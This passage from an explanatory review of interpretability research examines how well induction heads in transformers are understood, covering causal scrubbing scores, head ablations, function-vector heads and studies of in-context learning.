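
In the example, the average change is 1 for the restricted model and 1.5 for the scrambled one, so the explanation scores only 33%.

The textbook account explained 28.2% on this measure. Applied separately, the restrictions on values, keys and queries scored 64.1%, 53.3% and 48.7%. Allowing the other first-layer heads to pass on information about the relevant token raised the total from 28.2% to 48.6%, and adding a three-token window, the shortest that worked well, raised it to 55.2%. Finally, accounting for the copying that one head does without a match raised it to 73.5%.

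The simple account therefore falls well short on both measures, and the same additions help. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give a lower figure for the keys, even though they let the previous-token head attend to any position. On ordinary text, the induction heads' keys seem to depend on other inputs more than one would expect from the 79% figure.

The raw losses in the two studies are hard to reconcile. If the 0.160 is in nats, the model typically gave the right token a probability of 85%, which is remarkably high for such a small model. For the same selection of tokens, the 2023 paper reports an average change of 0.907 in its scrambled baseline. Losses cannot be negative, so if they average 0.160 and 0.213, the average change cannot exceed their sum, 0.373. The studies may have reported losses on different scales. That would not affect the percentages, but the possibility makes the difference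 of 0.053 a poor guide to how much the induction heads contribute in nats.

### What the low score counts against

A score of 35% is strong evidence that the textbook account doesn't completely describe what these two heads read, but much weaker evidence against the link between previous-token heads and induction heads. Keys whose only useful information was the previous-token head's record still recovered 79% on the selected tokens. The later versions kept that record and added other inputs.

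However, neither study reports a baseline for the 79%, which would be the share of the loss recovered when the keys come entirely from the unrelated text and the queries and values stay intact. The induction heads would then attend to more or less arbitrary positions, but they would still copy words from the right text, and words in a text tend to recur. That alone might recover 10% of the loss or 50%. The higher the baseline, the less of the 79% is due to the previous-token head.

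Both studies also test whether the named inputs are enough, not whether the heads need them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate the difference with a majority vote among identical voters. Any majority is enough to reproduce the result, so an explanation that leaves out the other voters can pass this kind of test. To test whether the induction heads need the previous-token head, a researcher would scramble only its record in their keys and leave every other input alone. Researchers used an earlier form of path patching to measure links between pairs of heads in this way, but neither study reports that experiment for these heads.

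The score concerns only the mechanism, so it doesn't affect whether the heads qualify as induction heads by their behaviour. *Some common confusion about induction heads* warns that people who cite the two definitions often overlook the difference.

### Doubts about the measure

In the discussion below *Causal Scrubbing*, one of the method's authors wrote that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret its percentages. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%. With much lower scores, he could not tell whether an explanation was mostly right but missing some details or too incomplete to be useful. He suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

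Another researcher in the discussion liked the method but worried that its standard for counting a circuit as real is too high. A third participant reported that an explanation of how small networks do modular arithmetic (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) held up quite well, so the standard is not impossibly high. Buck Shlegeris, one of the authors, was more pessimistic in a later review. He wrote that the results showed induction heads were not the simple circuit many people had claimed, and that such findings led his team to give up interpretability research. The induction results alone cannot support his pessimism about completely explaining large models.

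The method can also make an explanation look more complete than it is. Chan and colleagues point out that some circuits suppress a rule where it doesn't apply. If an explanation leaves those circuits out, the method scrambles them, which can improve predictions where the rule does apply.

Values borrowed from another text can also mislead the model, as they can in a resampled ablation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares borrowed values with a constant chosen to keep the loss as low as possible. The borrowed values gave the higher loss, even though a value from a closely matched text carries some information about the original text and the constant carries none. Li and Janson infer that most of the damage came from misleading the model, which they call spoofing. In the scrubbing study, spoofing could push the score either way. It raises the baseline of 0.213,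 which makes every explanation look better, but it also raises the restricted model's loss, which makes the explanation look worse. Repeating the experiment with constants instead of borrowed values would show how much this matters.

The model's design limits how far the results extend. It has only two layers and no MLPs. Like Elhage and colleagues' models, it also keeps positional information out of the residual stream, which almost rules out the pointer-arithmetic mechanism. GPT-2 may use both mechanisms, so its previous-token heads could contribute a quite different share of an induction head's keys.

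## Whether the heads do anything else, and how much in-context learning they carry

To find out whether an induction head does much besides copying, researchers have to look at it on other tasks. Olsson and colleagues did this for three heads in their largest model, which has 13 billion parameters and 40 layers.

### Three induction heads in a large model

| Head | Layer | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
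|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 or 26 (the paper gives both) | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The first head behaves like a textbook induction head. On the opening of Harry Potter, it helps predict repeated names, the phrase "a small son" and whole repeated sentences.

The team tested the second head on an English sentence about a temple, followed by its French and German translations. At each word of a translation, the head attends to the word in an earlier language whose meaning should come next. Its attention jumps back and forth where the languages order their words differently.

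The third head was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number is 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit. Across a range of similar problems, the head put about 65% of its attention from each colon on the correct positions. Attention spread evenly over all the earlier answers would put about 25% there. After "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", which has the same kinds of words, and not to "gray bird", which only shares the word "bird".

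Olsson and colleagues call these examples anecdotal and say they only make a wider role for induction heads plausible. The examples show that a head can pass the induction tests and also do something more abstract, but not how many heads do this or whether the model would translate worse without the second head.

### One function or several

Translating and copying may be the same operation, done with the same weights on different inputs. Suppose a head's attention score is five times the similarity between the current token and the token before each candidate. On random tokens, only an exact repeat is similar, so the head copies literally. In a translated text, the best match might have a similarity of 0.8. That match gets 85% of the attention if there are ten other positions, all with a similarity of 0. If an exact match is also present, it gets 70% and the loose match gets 26%.

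Olsson and colleagues suggest this possibility. They also suggest that a head may copy literally when it reads the tokens' own codes, and do something more abstract when it reads what earlier layers have added, such as a shared representation of an English word and its French equivalent. If so, much of the translating happens in earlier layers.

The translation head's copying score of 0.20 is a problem for the definition of an induction head. An induction head must raise the logit of the token it attends to, and any score above zero meets this requirement. But the scale runs to 1, and the team found that the head didn't always raise the right word's logit even when it attended to the right place. They guess that later layers process its output further. The copying score leaves out those layers, so it can miss this kind of contribution. If the definition included indirect effects, nearly any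 useful head with the right attention pattern might count as copying.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of what such a head might write. They looked for two kinds of copying head in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Token heads raise the probability of the next token in a random sequence. Concept heads raise the probability of later tokens in a word before the model has produced the first one. For example, when "waxwing" is split into "w", "ax" and "wing", they raise the probability of "ax" before the model has produced "w". Concept heads tend to attend to the end of a word, where models usually store its meaning.

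To see what concept heads write, the team took the heads' outputs while Llama-2-7b translated a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to produce the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. The heads had evidently passed on a meaning that later components could express in any language. A score based only on the attended token's logit would largely miss this.

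Feucht and colleagues also removed each kind of head. Without the token heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. Without the concept heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. It could still copy English words in both cases, since either kind of head can do this. These results show a double dissociation between literal and semantic copying, although the results for token heads in Pythia 6.9B were less clear. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy, turning "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines".

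One rule could produce both behaviours, but these models mostly use different heads for them. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues found looks unusual because it scored 0.85 for prefix matching on random tokens, while concept heads in Llama-2-7b reached only about 0.20 on a similar measure. Some heads are mixed. For example, head 2 in layer 11 of Llama-2-7b ranks third among the token heads and also attends to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a concept.

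### Heads with unrelated jobs

Translation resembles copying, but some heads do several things with no obvious connection. *Successor Heads* (2023) examines heads that make the next item in an ordered series a more likely prediction, such as "second" after "first". One of them, head 0 in layer 12 of the model studied, also completes acronyms from the words they stand for. On other texts it copies an earlier token or favours a larger number than one already mentioned. Completing acronyms is not a form of succession, though favouring larger numbers might loosely count as one.

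*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimates how many attention heads in GPT-2 small do more than one task. A sparse autoencoder breaks a layer's output into many simpler features, and the researchers inspected the ten features most strongly associated with each head. All ten were closely related for only 14 of the 144 heads, from which the researchers infer that about 90% of the heads do at least two tasks.

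The 90% figure depends on how people group features, and describing them more abstractly might yield fewer tasks. The team checked one head without using the autoencoder. They built a dataset for each of two tasks they had attributed to head 2 in layer 10, then removed each head in that layer one at a time. Removing head 2 hurt performance the most on both datasets. This is good evidence for one head, but the 90% is still a rough estimate.

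*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that if most heads have several jobs, ablating a head can show that it matters but not which job makes it matter. It cites a head in a four-layer transformer whose function changes with the context.

### Previous-token heads and wrong sums

A previous-token head moves information forward by one position, and what it moves depends on the contents of the residual stream at the earlier position. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, found heads with this attention pattern in a task that has little to do with copying. They gave six language models sums whose answers were all too large by one, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and asked for 3+3. All six learned to answer 7 at least some of the time, and did better with more examples.

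Ye and colleagues traced how Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, does this. They ran it on the wrong sums and on the same sums with correct answers. They then moved activations from the second run into the first, along one path at a time, and checked whether the model's preference shifted from 7 back to 6. Their explanation has three steps:

1. At each "=", the model drafts the ordinary answer, for example 2.
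2. At the next position, where the prompt has a 3, certain heads attend one token back to the "=". They bring the draft forward, so the vector at that position can register that the answer is one more than expected.
3. At the final "=", later heads attend to the earlier answers and write "add one" into the residual stream.

The team calls the later heads function induction heads. It identified six and replaced their outputs with those from the run on ordinary sums. With 16 examples in the prompt, accuracy on the altered task fell from 86% to 0%, and the model answered every sum in the ordinary way. Replacing six random heads made little difference. The same six heads also contributed to a simple letter cipher, to multiple-choice questions with every answer shifted by one letter, and to addition in base 8.

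In textbook induction, a previous-token head affects where the later head attends by changing its keys, but here heads with the same attention pattern affect what the later heads copy by changing the later heads' values. The later heads may also use the usual key connection to find the earlier answers, but this comparison couldn't show that because the "=" is in the same place in both runs.

Ye and colleagues' result supports the idea that a previous-token head is a general-purpose part. But to show that one head does both jobs, researchers would also need evidence that ordinary induction heads in Gemma-2 read from these particular heads. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* proposes the other use mentioned earlier, joining the pieces of split words, as one reason previous-token heads might form in a model with little incentive to copy, but doesn't test it directly.

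Counting a head's roles can also mislead, because position and grammar are hard to tell apart in heads like those in BERT. *The heads hypothesis* (2021) reports that, on average across four tasks, 71% of the heads that passed a test for a grammatical role also passed one for attending to nearby tokens. Many of these heads may have only one role despite passing both tests.

### How strong the original case was

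Olsson and colleagues hoped that abstract matching would let induction heads explain most in-context learning. Their own summary of the evidence was cautious:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

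For large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" relies partly on continuity, since the phase change looked much the same at every size. The paper argues that if large models used a different mechanism, at least one of its measurements should have shown it, and none did. It also warns that large models often behave differently from small ones.

### The comparison with function-vector heads

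Yin and Steinhardt (2025) made the most direct challenge in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. The comparison covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2.

They scored induction heads by their attention on repeated random tokens. The score for function-vector heads takes three steps:

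1. Average a head's output over many prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving the opposite of a word.
2. Shuffle the answers in those prompts, so that the examples no longer show the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt with the average in place of the head's own output, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

Induction heads and function-vector heads hardly overlapped. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. The zeros mean little for the smallest models, where the top 2% is only one to three heads. But the two scores were related. A typical function-vector head was at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, or roughly 50th to 100th place in a model with 1,024 heads.

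Yin and Steinhardt then removed between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models, but removing induction heads still reduced it more than removing random heads.

Some of the removed induction heads also had high function-vector scores, so the team repeated the experiment but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did no more damage than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top 2% of induction heads still did a lot of damage. The team suggests that earlier ablations, such as those by Crosbie and Shutova, may have credited induction heads with effects that came from heads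 of both kinds. This may partly explain the earlier results, but in Crosbie and Shutova's letter tasks the correct label already appeared in the prompt, so copying could also have helped.

The comparison was not quite even, because Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads for their effect on answers in tasks with examples, and induction heads only for where they attend. They used different tasks for choosing heads and for measuring the damage, but the tasks were of the same general kind, so we would expect heads chosen for their effect on answers to do better. Also, when a head has both properties, sparing it doesn't tell us which one made it important.

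Function-vector heads also differ from one another. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, tested three Pythia models on simple rules, such as labelling a pair of numbers A if their sum is more than 7. Some heads pushed the model towards the correct label and others pushed it away, and removing the second group raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. But one group that pushed the model away from the correct label on these rules pushed it towards the correct answer when the task was to give antonyms. In one case, removing both groups left the average preference for the correct label almost unchanged, although each had a clear effect by itself.

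### The answer depends on the measure

When Yin and Steinhardt used the in-context learning score instead of accuracy, removing induction heads had the larger effect in models with more than 345 million parameters, the reverse of the accuracy result. The difference shrank as the models grew.

The tasks with examples often need an answer that the model can't copy from the prompt, such as "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". Ordinary text is much more repetitive. In the training data for *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 31.7% of tokens completed a pair that had already appeared in the same context.

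The in-context learning score also favours induction heads because it doesn't change when damage is equal at both positions. For example, the score stays the same if removing function-vector heads raises both losses by 0.30 nats. It falls by 0.15 nats if removing induction heads raises the earlier loss by 0.05 and the later loss by 0.20, even though the later loss rises less than in the first case.

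In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found that, beyond the first few tokens, the damage from removing function-vector heads from a standard 3-billion-parameter model soon levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. Function-vector heads were still more important for predicting late tokens.

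Kapl and colleagues also trained two other models of the same depth, one that started with four layers and grew by duplicating them, and one that applied the same block of layers twice. Both relied more on induction heads than the standard model did, for tasks with examples as well as for late tokens. In all three models, function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for the tasks with examples. The share of in-context learning that depends on induction heads therefore varies with how a model acquires its layers, and no single percentage will hold for transformers in general.

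### Training without a reason to copy

Induction heads might have been a necessary stage in a model's development even if the finished model hardly relies on them to follow examples. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appear at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that become function-vector heads start with high induction scores, which then fall. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction may help the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may continue to do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall because their attention becomes more varied.

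*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* tests the stepping-stone idea by removing most of the incentive to copy. The researchers trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. For one, they left out the loss on every token that completed a repeated pair. At step 5,000, that model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. Leaving out the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect (93.5%). During training, only one of the altered model's 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

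The altered model did about as well as the ordinary model on 34 tasks that call for a new answer, with an average accuracy of 19.5% compared with 20.6%. When the researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples, the altered model did better, by 22.1% to 15.1%. It still developed function-vector heads, but its in-context learning score never made the sudden jump and appeared to get worse during training. On tokens that copying couldn't predict, the ordinary model's score didn't jump either, and the two models did not differ significantly.

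These accuracies are low, the main comparison uses one training run of each kind, and some copying survived. Even so, the results are strong evidence that the jump in the phase change mostly reflects copying, and that a model can learn to follow examples without first forming many strong induction heads. They may also answer Olsson and colleagues' question about continuity. A score that mainly tracks copying could be similar in small and large models even if large models relied on another mechanism for other kinds of in-context learning.

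### What the doubt leaves alone

Yin and Steinhardt dispute how much of a model's ability to follow examples comes from induction heads, but none of these results suggests that the heads don't copy. The evidence for copying comes from tests on random tokens, from weights and from ablations on repeated text. It would be just as strong if induction heads contributed nothing to translation or to naming capital cities.

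Doubt about how much in-context learning induction heads account for slightly supports the claim that they are specialised. If removing them had damaged every task with examples as badly as it damages copying, it would be hard to argue that they do little else. Feucht and colleagues found that removing token heads stopped Llama-2-7b from copying nonsense but left it able to translate, as one would expect if those heads have a fairly narrow function.
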